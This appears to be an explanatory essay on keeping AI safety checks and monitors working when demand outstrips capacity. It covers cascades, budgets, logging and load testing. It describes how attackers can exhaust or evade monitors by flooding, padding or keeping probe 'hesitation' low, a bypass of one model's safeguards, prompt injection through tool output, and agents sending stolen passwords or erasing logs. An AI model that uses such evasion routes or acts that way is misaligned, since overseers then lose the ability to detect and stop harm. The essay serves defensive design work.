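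Normally, YouTube's software flagged suspicious videos and human reviewers decided whether to remove them. A few hours after the mosque shootings, the company started removing every flagged video without waiting for a reviewer. In KETR's *YouTube's Chief Product Officer On How The Company Responded To Mosque Shootings* (2019), Neal Mohan, who then held that position, said the reason was the volume and variety of uploads.

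The number of reviewers may not have been the only difficulty. If each review took a minute, 60 people working without a break could have kept up with one upload a second, and Google had announced plans to employ up to 10,000 moderators. But reviewers would also have had to watch flagged videos that weren't copies, and any delay in removing the actual copies gave people more time to watch and copy them. Removing flagged videos before reviewing them eliminated that delay.

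This decision harmed legitimate uploaders. Mohan acknowledged that the software removed many acceptable videos, including some from news organisations, which had to appeal to get them back. YouTube didn't publish a count of these mistakes, so nobody outside the company can compare the harm the decision prevented with the harm it caused.

When the Covid-19 pandemic reduced the number of reviewers in 2020, YouTube relied more on software and removed more videos, rather than limiting removals to what the remaining staff could check, according to its *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). It deliberately accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

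Appeals against YouTube's video removals rose from 166,000 in the first quarter of 2020 to 325,000 in the second, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos in the second quarter, about half of those appealed, up from about 25% in the first. But uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of removals, so the reinstated videos were less than 1.5% of all removed videos. The real error rate was probably higher, because many uploaders may not have appealed wrongful removals.

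YouTube reduced the damage by assigning extra staff to appeals and by generally withholding strikes, its formal penalties, unless a person had reviewed the video or the software had flagged it with very high confidence. An AI developer could similarly block an answer automatically but wait for a human review before closing the account.

### Turning the check against other users

The main objection to failing closed is that an attacker can exploit it to cut off other people. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) showed in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* that an attacker can deny service to legitimate users by triggering false positives.

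Failing open and failing closed attract different attackers. If a service fails open, someone who wants a harmful answer may get it by overloading the checks. If it fails closed, that person gains nothing, but a competitor or vandal may overload the checks to disrupt the service.

The objection to failing closed is more serious when the check is easier to overload than the service itself. Somebody who floods a chatbot may exhaust the model before its automated checks, which use less compute, and failing closed then makes little difference to the outage. An approval queue with three reviewers is much easier to overwhelm, and blocking everything behind it would let an attacker stop the service with little effort.

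The choice also depends on how reversible the loss is. In the earlier example, an attacker who kept the check down for a whole day would cost the service $144,000 if it failed closed, but users would notice the outage at once and most could return the next day. Nobody can take back detailed instructions for a weapon once somebody has read them. The objection is therefore a good reason not to fail closed for spam but a weak one for weapons.

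### Delay, a weaker model or selective blocking

A developer can treat different traffic in different ways. The mildest option is to hold each exchange until its check finishes. If a check can handle 1,000 exchanges a minute and 1,200 arrive each minute, then after five minutes 1,000 are waiting and a new arrival waits about a minute. After an hour, the wait is 12 minutes.

A minute's delay is annoying in a chat but may hardly matter for an agent that works overnight. A twelve-minute delay is close to a refusal for most chat users. Delay therefore suits short surges, but the developer still needs a rule for exchanges that have waited too long.

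When the checks cannot keep up, a developer could also send requests to a less capable model. Anthropic already does this for suspicious requests. When its classifiers block a request to Claude Fable 5, it tells the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8. Users would still get an answer, and the weaker model might be unable to help with the most dangerous tasks.

Switching to a weaker model reduces harm only if that model lacks the dangerous ability. When Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify some software vulnerabilities, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same ones. Anthropic took this as evidence that the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work. But switching models provides little protection for a task both can do. The developer also needs enough spare capacity to run the weaker model during a surge.

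The third option is to fail closed only for the riskiest subjects. Suppose the 10,000 unchecked exchanges include one request for help with fraud, which would do $500 of harm, and have a 1 in 1,000 chance of including a weapons request that would do $10 million. The expected harm from failing open is then $10,500, of which $500 comes from the fraud request and $10,000 from the possible weapons request. Failing closed for everything still costs about $1,000.

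Now suppose a simple topic classifier is still working. It flags 5% of exchanges as weapons-related and misses 1% of the dangerous requests. Blocking those 500 exchanges costs about $50, the fraud request still does $500 of harm, and the missed weapons requests add an expected $100. The total is $650, less than the cost of either blocking everything or letting everything through.

If the topic classifier missed 5% of dangerous requests, the total would be $1,050, slightly more than the cost of blocking everything. Developers who plan to block selectively therefore need to measure how many dangerous requests their topic classifier misses. The classifier also has to keep running when the main check fails, so it shouldn't depend on the same hardware or queue.

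## Which designs keep coverage when demand exceeds the budget?

The choice between failing open and failing closed matters less if the checks seldom fall behind, but no single design ensures this. For instance, an automated check that uses very little compute doesn't relieve an overloaded team of human reviewers, and a per-account limit does little against somebody with thousands of accounts.

### A cheap check that never switches off

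A developer who runs short of capacity may be tempted to stop checking traffic that looks safe. One way to avoid this is to use a check that needs so little compute that switching it off would save almost nothing, and to release no answer until the check has scored it. Linear probes suit this role because a service with enough hardware to produce an answer can almost certainly run a probe on it too.

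DoorDash, an American food-delivery company, uses a cheap first check on live traffic, though its check is a separate small model. The company checks every chat message between customers and couriers before delivering it. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025) describes a first version with three layers. A free moderation service cleared about 90% of messages, a fast language model cleared most of the rest, and a slower, more precise one checked the last 0.2%. After several months, DoorDash had about 10 million data points and used them to train a small model that replaced the first two layers. Most messages now clear that model within 300 milliseconds, while those it flags can take up to three seconds. Low- and medium-severity safety incidents have fallen by 50% since the launch, but this is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the company may explain part of the fall.

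Preparation took the most work. In *SafeChat*, a conference talk published in August 2026 about the same system, Pereira says DoorDash spent about a month and a half just collecting data and has trained the small model nine times.

The talk also describes abusive messages that got through because they used abbreviations the small model didn't recognise. The language model might have understood them, but it never received them. DoorDash found out when people complained, and retrained the small model on similar messages.

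An always-on check also needs a substitute for when its servers fail, and the substitute must handle the full load or it will soon fail too. DoorDash switches to an outside company's slower moderation service. Pereira wouldn't use a language model as the substitute for chat, because it couldn't handle more than 4 million messages a day.

### Spending more on the harder cases

Several recent studies try to improve how a cascade chooses what to escalate. *D²-Monitor* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several steps instead of writing it word by word. A linear probe scores every step. If the scores repeatedly land near the line between safe and unsafe, a pattern the researchers call hesitation, the system passes the case to a larger probe.

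D²-Monitor was tested on four models and three datasets using the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful cases a check catches with the share of its flags that are correct. For one model, on a dataset of real chatbot conversations, D²-Monitor scored 90.3 out of 100, while a linear probe alone scored at most 77.2. D²-Monitor beat the best of eight alternatives by 1.4 to 3.5 points when the training and test data came from the same dataset, and by 2.7 to 4.3 points when they came from different datasets.

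D²-Monitor should also cope well with a surge, because its second stage is another probe. On average it used at most 0.93 million parameters per case, about 0.01% of an 8-billion-parameter model's size. Escalating every case would raise that to only about 1.6 million, or 0.02%. The drawback is weaker performance on unfamiliar data. Trained on one dataset and tested on the chatbot conversations, D²-Monitor scored between 71.6 and 75.3, while a small guard model with the same training scored 80.4.

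Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, used a full language model as the second stage and tried to keep escalation within a set budget. Their system predicts how much the language model would improve on the probe's verdict, and escalates only the cases where the predicted improvement is large enough. This differs from escalating whenever the probe is unsure, since the language model may do no better on those cases. With at most 35% of cases escalated, their method was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than one based on the probe's uncertainty.

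The researchers set the threshold using a statistical test on labelled examples, so that the escalation rate would stay within budget with at least 90% probability. The rate exceeded a 30% budget in only 3% to 4% of 500 trials. But this guarantee assumes that live traffic resembles the examples. A flood of unusual requests breaks that assumption, so escalation could exceed the budget just when capacity is short.

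An older method, the quota, escalates a fixed number of cases from each batch, so the hardware isn't overloaded whatever people send. With a batch of 128 and a budget of 20%, it escalates about 25 cases. However, 25 attention-grabbing but harmless requests could displace a harmful one, so a developer who uses a quota needs a rule for the cases that just miss it. Using a threshold instead requires spare capacity.

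*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar calibration to limit false alarms while a model is still answering. The monitor raises an alarm the first time its safety score falls below a threshold. The researchers count at most one false alarm per harmless conversation, however many times the monitor checks it, so the calibration already allows for repeated checks. For instance, with 199 harmless examples and a 5% limit, their simpler rule picks the most sensitive threshold that gives at most nine false alarms.

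The method kept false alarms within the limit on both kinds of task tested, mathematics and harmful conversations. It caught nearly all the harmful answers when the underlying classifier had been trained to catch them, but fewer than 80% of the successful attacks in recorded red-teaming conversations. In mathematics, it flagged wrong answers about halfway through on average.

The researchers also compared a separate verifier model with the answering model's own confidence in each word, which takes no extra compute to obtain. With false alarms limited to about 30%, the verifier caught over 90% of wrong answers and the confidence signal caught about half. An always-on check that needs no extra compute may therefore be poor. In other studies, trained probes do much better and need almost as little compute.

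None of these three studies tested its system against attackers who adapt to it. Liu and colleagues used fixed datasets that included many adversarial prompts, but none written to defeat D²-Monitor. They warn that an attacker who kept hesitation low could avoid the larger probe. Schirmer and colleagues list vulnerability to attack as a limitation that their monitor inherits from its classifier. DoorDash's users can adapt, as the abbreviations may show, but Pereira describes no organised attempt to break the system. The red-teaming of Constitutional Classifiers++ is much better evidence of how a system performs against adaptive attackers.

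### A fixed ceiling on the cost of each check

A check is easier to plan for if the compute it uses depends only on the length of the text it checks. This is true of a classifier that outputs a label or a score, but not of a guardrail that writes out its reasoning.

Guards may lose little accuracy without reasoning. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained guards with and without reasoning on the same examples and found that reasoning didn't make them more accurate. A label-only classifier with 395 million parameters reached an average F1 of 82.9 on public benchmarks with about a hundredth of the computation. Na cautions that the benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help, so a developer who expects subtle attacks may still want a reasoning check as the second stage.

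A check that generates text needs a limit on how much it writes, and the developer should count a check that reaches the limit as unfinished rather than clean. Retries need a limit too. If a request passes through three checks, each with a one-second time-out and two retries, the user could wait nine seconds.

*Send a SCOUT First* (2026) describes a system that lets an operator set either the longest acceptable delay or the highest acceptable rate of successful attacks. Given a limit on delay, the system chooses the safest threshold that meets it, and given a limit on successful attacks, it chooses the fastest. In tests on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads, escalation to the most computationally intensive check levelled off near 60%. The system withholds that check when it predicts that the result would be unreliable. This saves computation,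 but some of the hardest cases then get only the less intensive checks.

A ceiling on each check doesn't limit the total. Ten times as many requests still need ten times as many checks.

### Reserve capacity for peak escalation

The cost of a cascade depends on its escalation rate, so a developer has to decide how large a rise in escalations to prepare for. Suppose a service receives 10,000 exchanges a minute and normally escalates 5.5% of them, or 550. A second stage that can handle 2,200 a minute could cope with up to four times the normal traffic or an escalation rate of up to 22%, but not both at once.

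*StepShield* (2026) tested a cascade for AI agents in which fixed rules settled 74.2% of the agents' steps and a language model judged the rest. The savings stayed at 74% to 75% whether few or many of the agents were misbehaving, because the share of steps escalated to the model depended mostly on how complex the harmless steps were. A developer can therefore estimate the normal peak in escalations from ordinary traffic, without knowing how common misuse is. But someone could also raise the escalation rate with harmless, complicated requests, so the reserve has to exceed that peak.

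The developer also needs to measure its own escalation rate. DoorDash's 2025 article says the small model handles 99.8% of messages alone, while Pereira's 2026 talk says less than 10% go to the language model. With 4 million messages a day, the first figure means 8,000 escalations and the second could mean almost 400,000, so a reserve that is generous at the first rate could be far too small at the second. The two accounts may describe different versions of the system or use different counting methods.

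Automated checks may need only a small hardware reserve. If a probe cascade normally adds 1% to the computation for answers, as in Anthropic's estimate for Opus 4, a second stage with four times the normal capacity needs hardware equal to about 4% of that used for answers. In quiet periods, this hardware can check stored records, as long as live checks can interrupt that work immediately. The arrangement fails if the company uses the reserve to answer more customers, because they are likely to need it during the same busy hours as the checks.

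Reviewers are harder to add, since a company can't hire and train them in an afternoon. Staff from other teams could help if they had practised reviewing beforehand.

### Charging the sender for longer checks

A developer can check every request in full and include the cost in its price, instead of capping how much of each request is checked. Senders who pad their requests then pay for the extra checking, and the padding doesn't reduce coverage. AI companies already charge business customers by the token, so they could add this charge without a new billing system.

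The price has to follow the real cost, which can grow faster than the conversation's length. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared monitors for AI agents, including one that rereads the whole conversation after every message. For 70 messages of equal length, that monitor would process 2,485 messages' worth, while one that reads each message once would process 70. Doubling the conversation would roughly quadruple the rereading monitor's work. A developer who charged a flat rate per token would lose money on the longest conversations and might eventually run short of capacity for them. Storing intermediate results, as Anthropic's self-assessment does, avoids most of the rereading.

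The arrangement makes working on long documents more expensive for honest users. It also fails when the sender doesn't pay, because the service is free or the sender has stolen a customer's access key. Even when the sender does pay, the money can't buy extra reviewer hours at short notice.

### A checking budget for each account

Without separate budgets, one busy customer can use up the checks that everybody else needs. A developer can prevent this by giving each account a share of the capacity and lending any unused capacity to accounts that need more. Once an account has used its share and any it can borrow, the service has to hold or refuse its further requests, because letting them through unchecked would create a new gap in coverage.

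Suppose a service can run 1,000 resource-intensive checks a minute. In one minute, 99 honest accounts need eight checks each, or 792 in total, and an attacker sends requests that need another 5,000. The table shows what share of the honest accounts' requests is checked within that minute.

| The attacker uses | First come, first served | Equal share for each account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 account | 17% | 100% |
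| 100 accounts | 17% | 63% |
| 1,000 accounts | 17% | 11% |

Giving each account an equal share of the monitoring budget protects completely against an attacker with one account. If the attacker has 1,000 accounts, equal shares are worse than having no per-account budgets, because honest customers hold only 9% of the accounts.

The developer can correct this by giving new accounts a smaller share of the checks. If all new accounts together could use no more than 200 checks a minute, the 99 established customers would again get everything they need. Email providers have had good reason to distrust new senders, since Liu and Camp (2006) cite an industry estimate in *Proof of Work can Work* that more than 95% of email from previously unseen addresses was spam or otherwise malicious. Probably a much smaller share of an AI service's new customers are malicious, and under this rule the honest ones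 would wait in the same queue as the attacker. An attacker could also get around the limit by letting accounts age before using them, or by buying or stealing old ones.

Identity checks make accounts harder to replace. The Frontier Model Forum lists user verification and tiered access among developers' controls. A service could combine them by giving verified customers a larger checking budget and access to more capable models. In the earlier example, an attacker needed 200 accounts at $5 each to use up the spare capacity. If a verified account cost $100 to obtain dishonestly, the attack would cost $20,000 instead of $1,000. This may stop vandals, but not the well-funded companies behind the distillation campaigns, which could buy access through resellers. Verification also takes time, requires the company to hold sensitive documents and excludes people who can't or won't provide them.

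### Proof of work

In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed stopping spam by requiring the sender's computer to solve a puzzle before sending each email. The puzzle would take a lot of computation to solve but very little to verify. Someone sending a few messages would hardly notice the extra work, but someone sending millions would need far more computers.

*"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (Laurie and Clayton, 2004) calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be, considering two kinds of spammer. It estimated that an average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists.

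A spammer who buys computers might spend $1 a day on each and want another $1 in profit. At 0.1 cents per email, a price spammers have charged in the past, each computer would have to send 2,000 emails a day. The puzzle therefore has to take at least 43 seconds to keep each computer below that number.

The other kind of spammer hijacks computers with a virus and pays nothing for them. People sent about 25 billion legitimate emails a day, so keeping spam to 1% of that would allow 250 million spam emails a day. A million hijacked computers could then send only 250 each, which requires a puzzle that takes 346 seconds to solve for each email.

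Laurie and Clayton then looked at one weekday's email from about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider.

| | Spammers buy computers | Spammers hijack a million computers |
|---|---|---|
| Time to solve each puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Limit compared with the average honest sender | About 8 times, allowing for slower computers | About 4 times |
| Customers who exceed the daily limit | 0.62% | 1.56% |
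| Customers who exceed the hourly limit | 5% | 13% |

The hourly figures are higher because many people switched on their computers shortly before sending their email, while a spammer's computers could work all day. These numbers come from the September 2004 revision of Laurie and Clayton's paper, which corrects an arithmetic error in the May version.

Adam Back, who invented the best-known puzzle system for email, objected that senders might need to do the work only when first writing to somebody. Laurie (2004) replied in *Proof-of-work analysis* that the paper was meant to test proof of work by itself, and that such additions might change the result but would bring many complications. Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* later proposed puzzles only for suspected spam.

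Liu and Camp made the work required to send an email depend on the sender's record. In the simpler of their two schemes, a sender with a new address spends 350 seconds on each email. This falls to 10 seconds after 14 emails without a spam flag, and any flag raises it to 350 again. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 1% of honest email, as they assume, and a flagged sender needs another 14 clean emails to return to 10 seconds. An honest sender would then average about 55 seconds per email, and a spammer whose messages the filter catches 98% of the time would average almost exactly 350.

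This answers the original objection fairly well, but only because a spam filter separates the two groups. An AI developer who set prices or budgets by an account's record would likewise depend on the safety checks for that record. If the checks fell behind, attackers' accounts would look less suspicious than they should.

Hijacked computers remained the main problem for proof of work without such a record. According to CircleID, Dwork agreed that they made it unusable. Shostack + Friends (2009) added that honest senders were often using smartphones while spammers had compromised servers. Paid AI services have little use for puzzles because their customers already pay money. A free service might consider puzzles, but it should first calculate how much attackers can spend and how much they can steal, as Laurie and Clayton recommend for any such scheme.

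### Keeping records for later review

When a service can't check every exchange live, the developer can save the unchecked ones and check them later. If a surge leaves 200,000 exchanges unchecked and the service normally has room for 20,000 extra checks an hour, it would clear the backlog in ten hours.

OpenAI has proposed something similar for AI agents. Its plan, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025), is to log every agent action in a database that nobody can edit, and to have monitoring programs search it later for evidence of harm. If the log could be edited, an agent or intruder with access to it could remove the evidence.

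Storing private conversations is cheap compared with running a model, but it raises the privacy problems that led Anthropic to let some customers hold their own records. Later review works well for sustained misuse, such as distillation or a romance scam that runs for weeks, because the developer can still stop most of it. Its main weakness is that it comes too late to stop a single detailed answer about a weapon, a payment or the theft of data.

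To measure how little time there may be to stop an attack, Pramod and colleagues built about 6,200 records of AI agents at work, using a language model to play the agents and, in many cases, their tools. For each harmful record, they marked a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's goal. In one example, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and sends the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 71 would correctly flag the attack, but too late to stop the agent from sending the passwords.

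The typical window was ten messages when a user had split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts, but only two when the attack came from instructions planted in a tool's output. The monitors that judged the agent's actions separated harmful from harmless records very well, but all 17 monitor configurations were poor at raising the alarm within the window when the user had split up the task. A developer who tests only whether a monitor eventually detects harm will therefore overestimate how much harm it prevents.

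DoorDash also can't block insults in phone calls, because the other person hears them before its system has analysed them. The company can only end the call and offer to cancel the order. Contact between a customer and a courier lasts 40 minutes at most, so a review the next morning could lead to a ban but couldn't protect anyone during the delivery.

The developer should reserve live checks for actions that could cause irreversible harm, or hold those actions until a check finishes. For example, an agent could continue to read and draft but wait before sending money or data.

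### Treating a surge as an alert

Flooding and padding change the amount and shape of traffic, and a developer can measure both without judging the content. Counters for length, volume and escalation use almost no resources and keep working when the checks fall behind. Google's *The One with Parker Barnes, Felipe Tiengo Ferreira, and AI*, a podcast episode on the reliability of online services, discusses the need for this kind of drift detection in AI safety.

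In one of Liu and colleagues' datasets, 47% of all prompts were adversarial, compared with between 64% and 88% of the prompts that D²-Monitor escalated. A jump in escalations may therefore mean that somebody is testing the system, even if the second stage clears most of the requests.

A large service should be able to detect small changes in its escalation rate. If each of 10,000 exchanges has an independent 5.5% chance of escalation, the total will usually be between about 505 and 595, and a total of 650 would be very unlikely by chance. Real traffic varies more, since many people may ask about the same news story, so the developer should set the alarm threshold from past records.

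The same method produces too many false alarms when applied to single accounts. An account that sends 20 exchanges a day has about a 0.4% chance of five or more escalations, but with 50,000 such accounts, about 200 would reach that number every day. It is better to watch the total and, when it jumps, identify which accounts caused the rise. The alert should go to engineers on call, because the review team may already have too much to read.

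A surge alert won't catch an attacker who increases traffic slowly enough to shift the baseline, or one who needs only a few requests. A successful product launch can also trigger it, so the first response should be mild, such as bringing in reserve capacity or slowing the accounts responsible, until somebody has investigated.

### Testing the system under load

A defender can find many of these weaknesses before an attacker does by replaying recorded traffic through a copy of the system at several times the normal rate. The recording should include known harmful examples, so the test measures both whether the checks run and what they catch. The test should raise volume, length and escalation separately and then together, because each can exhaust a different part of the system.

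The table applies this to the second stage described above, which can handle 2,200 escalated exchanges a minute.

| Traffic per minute | Escalation rate | Escalated | Beyond capacity | Share of escalated exchanges left unchecked | Share of all traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.5% | 550 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 30,000 | 5.5% | 1,650 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 50,000 | 5.5% | 2,750 | 550 | 20% | 1.1% |
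| 30,000 | 11% | 3,300 | 1,100 | 33% | 3.7% |
| 10,000 | 44% | 4,400 | 2,200 | 50% | 22% |

In the third row, the second-stage check misses 1.1% of all traffic, which is a fifth of everything the first stage found suspicious. Coverage figures should therefore be separate for each stage and for each part of a long request.

The test should also record how long the slowest 1% of checks take, because the average delay can look acceptable while a few users wait for minutes. It should continue after traffic returns to normal, since a backlog can last much longer than the surge that caused it.

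Unchecked traffic is the easiest result to miss, so the developer should compare the number of exchanges that entered the system with the number that received a finished verdict, and account for any difference. Switching off one check during the test will show whether the system fails open or closed as intended, and whether the substitute check can handle the load.

Running new checks on live traffic without letting them act is useful for measuring accuracy at normal demand, but it gives little idea of what happens at five times that level. DoorDash ran such a trial for two weeks, sending every image through an outside service, and rejected the service because it produced too many false positives.

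Review teams need their own exercise, in which extra cases arrive over a whole shift, including some known harmful ones near the end. Pereira found that people who had to label more than about a thousand test examples stopped caring about their answers. A review team could also clear its queue on time by no longer caring about its answers, so the exercise should measure how many of the harmful cases reviewers recognise as well as how many cases they close.
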